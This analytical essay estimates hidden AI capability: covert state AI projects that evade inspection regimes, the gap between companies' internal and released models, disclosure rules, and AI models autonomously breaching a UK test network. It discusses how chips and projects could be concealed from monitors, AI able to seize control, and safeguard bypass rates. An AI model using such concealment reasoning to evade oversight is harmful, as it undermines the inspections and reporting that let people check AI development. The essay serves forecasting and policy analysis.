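Armies buy a surprising amount through public procurement notices, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used to study how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is adopting AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, much of it on autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and logistics. Only about 8% of the suppliers were on an American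 sanctions or export-control list. A second CSET report, *Silicon Twist* (2022), identified 97 AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them.

That second finding was useful to people writing export controls, but it is almost useless for measuring scale. Ninety-seven chips fill about a dozen servers, and a large training run needs a thousand times as many chips. The notices leave out classified purchases and any computing that the military rents or borrows from companies, which don't have to publish their purchases. The notices show what kinds of things an army wants and who it buys from, but if they don't mention a large cluster, that is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

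Trade and company records can identify specific shipments and organisations, but not the full extent of hidden activity. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through third countries between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per H100, a price that fits several known smuggling cases, that is about 540 chips, less than a thousandth of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), from Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such networks, counts 856 organisations involved in China's AI data-centre buildout and finds that at least 88 have documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. These ties help an analyst decide where to look first, but they are far from proof of a secret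 project, and one organisation in ten may not be a high figure in a country whose government involves itself in most large companies.

People are the other source of evidence. An insider can reveal a site that no satellite would pick out, as Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of telling outsiders about it. With 500 people, there is a 39% chance that at least one does so in a year, and with 50 people a 5% chance. The risk is lower if the state chooses its staff carefully or punishes the families of those who talk. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, which colleagues who share a grievance don't. Still, small projects are harder to find because they have fewer people who might talk, as well as less machinery to detect.

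Outsiders can also watch where known specialists work, much as Flyorov noticed which physicists had stopped publishing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six include satellite surveillance but only two include monitoring where researchers work.

### How much AI 2040 expects a cheat to hide

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published the most detailed public estimate of a covert AI project in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, a plan to prevent such projects. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres, which delays AI far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040. The agreement would fail if either country could hide enough chips to build such AI alone.

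*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) says that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its author, Scott Alexander, also wrote parts of the scenario, which gives slightly different figures, as Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) points out. In the scenario, investigators fail to trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners had retired the chips. They later find half of that 1% in satellite images.

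Koopmanschap and Barten's missing million is about 5% of today's stock, more than three times the share that Alexander expects to stay hidden. The two estimates don't really conflict, because Epoch AI was working from public sources, while in the scenario governments have the chipmakers' customer lists and a right to inspect. No government has tried this, so we can only guess whether those powers would be enough to reduce the hidden share from 5% to 1.5%.

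Percentages also make the problem look smaller than it is. The scenario treats 2,800 H100-equivalents as 0.001% of the world's computing power in 2029, which implies a total of 280 million. One percent of that total would be 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the amount missing now.

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, a competent effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This covers only the diversion. The project would then have to stay hidden for as long as it ran, so the estimate has the form

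chance of success = chance of staying hidden × chance of being fast enough, if hidden

The AI Futures Project puts the product below 10%. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gave about the same figure for the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts before 2040. The same person thought the deal itself had more like a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading by then.

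The figure seems to be low mostly because a covert project would progress slowly. The team thinks such a project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. It also estimates that with 10 times less computing power, AI that improves AI would progress 6 times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds at 30 times less, progress would be about 14 times slower, with a range of 6 to 22. Eli Lifland, a team member, estimates that companies racing at full speed would need about a year to get from AI that automates programming to AI that could seize control. A covert project would then need about 14 years, or about 6 at the low end of the range.

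A slow project is also exposed for longer. If outsiders had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 23% chance of staying hidden for 14 years and a 53% chance of staying hidden for 6. An error in the estimated slowdown therefore affects both the estimated chance that the project finishes by 2040 and the estimated chance that someone finds it before it finishes. The chances of staying hidden would be higher if every year's search had the same blind spots.

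The team acknowledges that this is shaky. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the effect of computing power on research speed among the questions that most need work. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection. In the scenario, cheating isn't worthwhile because the chance of success is under 10%, but a state might sign the deal mainly to slow its rival and run a secret project on the side because it costs little. That seems right to me as a point about forecasting, since a covert project could be much more likely to exist than to succeed.

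### Why inputs don't measure progress

Some critics think that even perfect chip counts would show too little. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) responds to a proposal that the United States and China should deter each other from racing ahead in AI by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, which requires each side to know how far the other has got. The article argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data matter too, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to notice. It also describes the opposite error, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concludes that it is surging ahead. American missile estimators made much the same mistake when they treated Soviet factories as if they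 were missiles.

The article's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 caused technology shares to fall in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and the Trump administrations said that DeepSeek had surprised them. The company had reported training the underlying model, V3, for a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Under the same assumptions as before, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations. In 100 days, 100,000 chips could do almost 90 times as many. DeepSeek's chips would have drawn less than 3 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect.

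However, DeepSeek had published V3, with a technical report, about a month before the panic, so the episode is poor evidence about how well states can conceal AI projects. It is better evidence that people who judged Chinese AI by the number of chips hadn't looked at how effectively Chinese researchers were using them.

In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee in 2025, Allen raised the question of whether DeepSeek had lied about using only H800s, and reported hearing from industry sources that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. A correct chip count would have helped outsiders a good deal if DeepSeek secretly used many more chips, but it would not have warned them if DeepSeek was truthful and the surprise was its efficiency. The case therefore can't support both the view that chips don't matter and the view that outsiders failed to count them.

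China as a whole is a clearer example. It has around 9% of the world's AI computing power on the figures above, yet the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only months. Anthropic supports export controls, so it has some reason to stress the American lead. It describes that lead as substantial in computing power but says that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. A follower with few chips can stay close when it can read the leader's papers and study the leader's products. Nothing in this record shows that it could overtake the leader in secret.

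How much a shortage of chips holds back a covert project depends mostly on where its algorithms come from. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and the project can copy every improvement from published research. It then reaches today's best level after

delay = log(shortfall in computing) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

With 30 times less computing power, that is log 30 / log 3, or about 3 years. The earlier calculation gave 14 years because it assumed that the project has to find the improvements itself, so its research slows along with its computing power.

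The AI 2040 plan makes copying easier because it requires companies to publish nearly all their research. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this builds up a stock of known techniques that the governments have judged too dangerous to use, and that a state that breaks the deal could apply all of them almost at once. The AI Futures Project answers that the plan also slows research on algorithms and steers companies towards improvements that a covert project couldn't exploit, because they work only with enormous computing power. A commenter on the scenario who shares this view estimated that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, and only a tenth of each year's improvement (measured in logarithms) helps a small project, the delay grows from 3 years to 31.

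The same shortage of chips could delay a covert project by three years or by three decades, depending on a percentage that nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project itself lists the effect of limiting large experiments on software progress as an open question. I think this effect matters more to the dispute than the share of chips that inspectors could find. Halving the number of hidden chips adds well under a year to the delay in the three-year case and about six years in the three-decade case.

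An upper limit on a state's hidden chips is still useful for testing specific claims. Suppose someone says that a state has secretly trained a model that would take 10^27 operations with the best published methods, and a forecaster is confident that the state could not have hidden more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days those chips could do 3.5 × 10^25 operations. For the claim to be true, the state must have used methods almost 30 times as efficient as any published, trained the model for nearly eight years, or secretly used chips that are publicly known to exist. The forecaster can give each explanation a probability. In most countries with a large cloud industry, the use of known chips should get the highest probability.

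## Estimating what AI companies have built but not released

An *internal model* is one that a company's staff use but outsiders can't. It is harder to detect than a state's secret project because the company's data centres are publicly known and look the same in satellite images whichever model is running. But companies need revenue, so they have usually released their best models eventually, and people could then estimate how long the company had kept each one internal.

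### The gaps on record

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives three examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). OpenAI finished *pretraining* GPT-4 (the first training stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text) about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, ten months after the first reports of a project called Q*. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model.

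The seven-month gap for GPT-4 and the ten-month gap for o1 measure different things. Models need more work after pretraining, and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. So for most of the seven months, OpenAI had a less finished model than the one it released. The ten months for o1 are counted from a leak, so OpenAI had the underlying idea for at least that long before the release, but what it had in November 2023 may have been much weaker than o1.

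The figure for Mythos Preview covers only the time until outsiders could read about the model, when hardly any of them could use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts even that gap at six weeks or more. Anthropic then shared the model with selected defenders, a group that grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). The general public had to wait until June 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* describes Fable 5 as a locked-down version of a stronger model, Mythos 5.

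| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | end of pretraining | release | about 7 months |
| o1 | first reports of Q* | release | about 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | internal use | published test results | 1 to 1.5 months |
| Mythos Preview | internal use | public launch of Fable 5 | about 3 months or more |

A release can also end the lead for one ability but not another. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anyone estimating OpenAI's hacking abilities should therefore not assume that the lead ends on Astra's release date.

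Several results published in 2026 came from models that weren't publicly available. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are, and Vassilevska Williams credited an internal Anthropic model with the proof. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

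Each proof shows a minimum capability for the internal model and a date by which the company had it. It doesn't show how far the internal model is ahead of public models. A public model might have found the same proof with enough attempts, and nobody publishes a list of the problems the internal model failed to solve. Giving both models the same set of open problems would be a better test, but only the company can run it.

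### What an insider knows

Shlegeris imagined owning a crystal ball that shows everything he would know *n* months from now. He used his examples to estimate the *n* at which it would be as helpful for making AI go well as taking a job at a leading AI company. His median guess was 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

He had several reasons for choosing such a low number. Competition makes companies release models soon after finishing them. Open-weight models aren't far behind, which suggests the companies have few important secrets about building models. Employees mostly learn about their own company, and even there they see only part of what the chief executive sees. Insiders also get surprised. ChatGPT's success astonished people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 was better than most staff at American companies had expected.

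AI companies have kept some important findings secret. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google DeepMind published them.

The 2.5 months are a poor estimate of how far ahead internal models are. Shlegeris thought the most valuable thing employees know is how companies train their models to behave and deal with problems, and he doubted that employees learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders. He is also unusually well connected, so someone without his contacts would gain more from a job at an AI company than he would.

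In the replies to Shlegeris, one commenter argued that people inside the companies work on ideas for years before anyone knows whether the ideas will succeed, and that many trade secrets have never leaked. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with how little open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and suggested that open-weight developers might be copying from closed models' outputs, that open-weight models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Open-weight models lag further behind on tests with private questions, which somewhat supports the idea that they are worse than they look. If they are, Shlegeris's guess is probably a bit low.

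He also warned that the gap could grow. A company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull clearly ahead and then have less reason to release its best model. It might sell finished products that reveal little about the underlying model, and gossip between companies might stop. Each month of delay would also matter more, because AI would progress further in that time.

Part of that warning has already come true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent time inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. There is less sign that any company feels safely ahead of the others,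 the other half of Shlegeris's condition.

### Turning a lead into a capability

The formula for adding a lag to public tools also works for companies. If the length of hacking task that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research found, a company with a 2.5-month lead has a model that can handle tasks 2^(2.5/5.7) = 1.4 times as long as the best public models can. With a 10-month lead, the tasks are 3.4 times as long. When the best public models can handle three-hour tasks, the internal model could handle tasks of about four hours with the shorter lead and ten hours with the longer one.

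The result depends on the growth rate as well as the lead. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of eight months for performance in some areas. At the other extreme, progress twice as fast as Lyptus measured would mean a doubling time of 2.85 months. The last column is a stress test rather than a forecast, because METR's factor of two is for capabilities in general and only at Anthropic.

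| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 2.85 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 2.5 months | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 7 months | 1.8× | 2.3× | 5.5× |
| 10 months | 2.4× | 3.4× | 11× |

The growth rate hardly affects the estimate when the lead is six weeks, but it changes the estimate almost fivefold when the lead is ten months. A forecaster who expects long leads therefore needs to put much more effort into estimating the trend.

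The conversion's biggest weakness is that it assumes smooth growth, when companies improve in steps from one model to the next. If someone had known in March 2026 that Anthropic had a new model and would announce it after six weeks of internal use, the formula would have put that model at 1.2 times the public level. The model was Mythos Preview, one of the two that made the sudden jump in hacking ability that April. A company that has just released its best model may have almost nothing in reserve, and one about to announce a new model may have a whole step in reserve, but the formula gives both the same average.

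The company's own staff may also get more out of the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that companies use internally and that are designed to comply with any request, whereas public versions refuse many requests that involve hacking. A company can also use more tokens on each task than outside testers do. Lyptus got a 3.4-fold gain from using five times as many tokens. With that token budget and a lead of only 2.5 months, a company could be at about 4.6 times the published level.

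Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure. The record of gaps between internal and public models is also right-truncated, because it leaves out any strong model that a company has kept entirely to itself.

### Whether companies will keep their best models

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of leading companies. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. In a separate count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve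 advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model also helps competitors. Ten participants mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would *distil* a released model (train their own on its outputs). Ten gave money as a reason to expect release instead. A startup founder said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want revenue growth. Seven thought the government might stop a company from keeping such models to itself.

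The study is more useful for these reasons than for its percentages. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, many of them invited because they had written about AI that improves itself, and an AI model sorted their answers into categories. The forecast has since been partly tested. Kinniment and colleagues found that *public* models are quickly getting better at AI research, so companies have not kept the whole capability back. They have instead delayed some models and released others in a limited form.

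In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect that companies will increasingly reduce outside access to gain an advantage, and that some advanced systems may only ever be used inside the company. A company could pay for this by selling weaker models while keeping the best for research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 blog post, argues that a company could hide a lot this way. If AI systems do most of the research, the company can monitor them completely and erase their memories, and few people need to know about the work. That leaves fewer possible leakers, as in the calculation for state projects. An employee who did speak out might be dismissed as another person exaggerating what AI can do.

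The post's author still thought a fully secret breakthrough somewhat unlikely, given how much money, electricity and staff it would take. A commenter thought the evidence so far was against companies keeping their best models secret, since cheap models that are slightly worse can do much of the same work and no company can be sure of its lead. That is a fair reading of the record up to 2025, but it is weaker as a prediction, because the argument for withholding depends on models that do most of a company's research, and those didn't exist then.

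Governments can also widen the gap. On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5 to comply with a US national security order. Public access resumed on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A forecaster who models only companies' commercial incentives will miss these government restrictions.

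For now, a long lead looks less likely than a short one but too likely to ignore. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to a lead of 1.5 months and a 20% chance to one of 10 months would get an average of 1.6 times the public level. Quoting only that average would be a mistake, because on these assumptions the true figure is 1.2 if the lead is short and 3.4 if it is long.

### What the reporting rules reveal

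Three sets of rules now require companies to report something about internal models. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | What companies must provide | Main gaps for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | the summaries are confidential and leave out the test data; no definition of "extensive" internal use |
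| New York's RAISE Act | quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | the register lists companies, not their internal models; no whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | detailed reports on models placed on the market; incident reports | for a purely internal model, the main document is a general safety framework |

None of the three lets a regulator find out independently which internal models exist. The companies also largely decide when a change is big enough to report. This works poorly for internal models, because staff can keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems without ever producing a version that looks like a release.

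Quarterly reports can also come too late to reveal a model before its announcement. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, there is about a 46% chance that a quarter ends during those weeks. Otherwise, the first summary covering the model is due after the announcement. Regulators would receive about three summaries during a ten-month gap, so these rules work best for models kept secret for a long time, which are more worrying. The public sees the summaries only if a regulator or the company publishes them.

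The federal arrangement reveals even less. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The framework covers only models that a company is about to release, so officials would not learn through it about a model that a company means to keep. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

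Voluntary access also depends on developers trusting the government. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, published after the June order, a cyber law expert asked why any developer would cooperate if it thought the government acted drastically on inaccurate tests. The government can also lose access for other reasons. Defense One described a report that NSA testers had lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Anthropic's programme for defenders. Outsiders therefore can't assume that officials know what the companies have built.

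### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside the companies get the best view of internal models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and had no right to veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements that let METR and three other organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

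The terms of a review affect how much outsiders can infer from a favourable report. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But suppose that evaluators find serious problems in 30% of reviews and companies block half of those. Outsiders would then see problems in only about 18% of published reviews, and they couldn't tell from any single review that others were missing.

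Even when a company can't veto an outside assessor's conclusions, it can still withhold the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that redactions had happened, and list which evidence they covered. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to people who had seen all of it, so the published range of 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration partly reflects uncertainty that insiders share.

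METR's right to point out redactions is valuable because it lets readers know when a conclusion rests on withheld evidence. They can then decide whether to trust METR, and they won't assume the withheld evidence is weak just because the published evidence is.

Access has also revealed a disagreement that would otherwise have stayed private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date. On the 5.7-month doubling trend, the frontier would have advanced by a factor of about 1.6 in that time.

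### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish the exact dates of discovery or their methods, so outsiders still did not know exactly what the models could do.

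The statement came at the end of a confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*. On Monday, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other US government offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The companies later said that Wednesday's discoveries were unrelated to Monday's attack, though many people had assumed they were the same.

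Nobody has said which systems the undisclosed weaknesses affect, or whether they break those systems outright or only make them somewhat weaker than cryptographers had believed. People online guessed, among other things, that RSA was broken and that banks were days from disaster, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose, although investors had no more information than anyone else.

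The reassurance carries little information, because companies and officials would probably say much the same about anything short of an emergency. Outsiders can learn more from Anthropic's past behaviour. In July it had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The attack it published on that Monday in late November wasn't practical either. When a company publishes its harmless findings but withholds one, outsiders have reason to think the withheld one is more serious.

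Both companies also brought forward the switch of their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is informative because it was expensive. Suppose a forecaster had put a 20% chance on the weaknesses letting a well-funded attacker break a widely used system within a few years. Companies that knew of such a danger might hurry like this 80% of the time. Companies that had found only a theoretical flaw might do so 30% of the time, since they already had quantum computers and improving AI to worry about. The first figure is about 2.7 times the second, which raises the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 40%.

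Two companies found such weaknesses separately and within months of each other, which suggests that neither can count on a long lead. The statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third team with a similar model could probably find them soon. If they found different ones, there are probably many more, as when two teams find different flaws in the same software. The companies warned that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research. According to Digg, the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked them to pause this work. They announced no pause, and they and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

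### The disclosures that would help most

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes about 15 disclosures and prioritises four. Under these four, companies would disclose which worrying behaviours they watch for in internal models, what safeguards they use, what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and broadly how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. The list is meant for people who oversee safety, and only the comparison of abilities would help much in estimating how capable unreleased models are.

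For that purpose, the least burdensome useful disclosure is the date on which each model went into internal use. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but gave the question a lower priority. Yet a company that waited until a model's release to publish this date would reveal little more than its development schedule. A few years of such dates from every leading company would replace the handful of inconsistently measured gaps that forecasters have now, though they wouldn't cover models that are never released.

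A current comparison of internal and public abilities would also cover those models. An outsider who thinks the lead could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10 months has to allow for internal models 1.2 to 3.4 times as capable as public ones. If the company reported every 90 days that its best internal model was less than 1.5 times as capable as its best public one on a named set of tests, that would rule out most of the range. However, disclosing a large gap would encourage rivals to race and help spies choose their targets. Broad bands reveal less than scores, and Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators and evaluators, or publishing them after a delay. Anthropic accepted some of this risk when it published detailed test results for Mythos Preview before any general release.

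The share of a company's computing that goes to running unreleased models would be the best warning that it had begun to keep its best work for itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting a monthly average, though they fear that publishing a sudden rise could push competitors to raise their own share. The figure is also among the most sensitive a company has, since it shows how much the company is investing in automated research and could hint at a new model long before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes measuring how much AI speeds up capability growth inside a company, but that measurement is sensitive too, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

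The cryptographic findings are the hardest case. If the companies named the affected systems, the owners could replace those first, but attackers would also know where to look, and they might have a model almost as good as the one that found the weakness. Once the owners have replaced the systems, the companies could publish the date of discovery at much less risk. Forecasters would then have one more measured lead, this one from a case where two companies held the same kind of secret at once.

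## Combining the evidence and scoring the forecast when the truth arrives late

A forecaster has to combine measured lags, chip counts, company statements and a period of silence into one probability. Suppose the question is whether, by March 31, 2027, a certain kind of state hacking agency will have an AI system that can break into a well-defended test network without human help. Two American models could already do this in late 2026, so the forecast is mostly about how soon such an agency will get the same ability.

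### The test behind the forecast

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. AISI deliberately left a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

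*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished AISI's much weaker 32-step network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

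If the 12 runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable under the test conditions. But OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't show how much those conditions helped.

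AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), partly because the models did original security research of a kind it hadn't seen before. That is fair for what the models could do on a test network with more time and money, but less convincing for real networks, where someone may notice the intruder.

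These models have also faced harder tests than Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests from September on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top tier.

### Wording the question

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. That is a sensible threshold for a safety policy but a poor forecasting question, because two judges could disagree about "many" and "hardened". Zero Energy gives a narrower standard:

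> On March 31, 2027, will the state's main hacking agency be able to run an AI system that breaks into Zero Energy, or a network that independent reviewers judge equally hard, in at least five out of ten attempts? The system gets no human help, faces no defenders, starts with the same access the OpenAI models had, and may cost up to $10,000 per attempt. Declassified records or sworn testimony from officials with access to the programme will settle the question if they appear before the end of 2050. Otherwise, the question closes without an answer.

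The agency must be able to use the system with its safeguards off and without a foreign company's permission, so an ordinary account doesn't count. OpenAI tested attempts to bypass Astra's hacking safeguards and found that it refused 91.5% of requests. A company can also close a suspicious account.

The type of state matters as much as the wording. The agency in this example is experienced and belongs to a country outside the Five Eyes alliance. That country has at least one company that trains large AI models, though none of the leading ones. The question would be much easier to answer for Britain, because AISI, a state body, ran GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off from November 10 to 13, before the public could use the model.

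### Three routes to the capability

The agency could use a domestic company's model if the model were good enough and the agency had access to it. Such access can be ordinary. AISI staff spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to search the institute's own cloud systems for mistakes, and fixed one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. That work was defensive, and the country had friendly relations with the companies, but a state that can give orders to its companies needs less goodwill from them.

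It could also adapt an open-weight model. These models have trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly 4 to 7 months. Counting from September 2026, when Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, that lag would put a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. Experts may be able to shorten the wait. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm's testers found only Claude Mythos could finish breaking into a live network, until a cheap piece of added software closed the gap between it and other models. Nobody has shown that adding such software would work on Zero Energy.

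Finally, the agency could train a model itself. But it would need scarce chips and staff, and it has little reason to do so if domestic companies are doing the same work better.

These routes are not independent. The AI hacking ability AISI has seen is increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains. One company may also supply two of the routes by giving the agency its best model and releasing a slightly older one to everybody. It therefore helps to imagine two situations, one in which the best developers outside the leading American companies reach the Zero Energy level by March 31 and one in which they don't. Every percentage in the table is invented or calculated from invented ones.

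| Route | Other developers reach the level (50%) | They don't (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company's model | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| Adapted open-weight model | 65% | 5% | 35% |
| The agency's own project | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| At least one route | 84% | 11% | 47% |

The chances in the second situation are above zero because a company might have a good model that outsiders don't know about, or the agency's experts might make up for a weaker model.

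A forecaster who ignored the common cause would use only the averages. The chance that all three routes fail would be 0.73 × 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.45, leaving a 55% chance that at least one works. The last row treats the routes as independent only within each situation. The chance that all three fail is 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.92 = 0.16 in the first situation and 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.89 in the second. These average to 0.53, leaving a 47% chance that at least one works. The common cause therefore lowers the estimate by eight points without changing the average chance of any single route.

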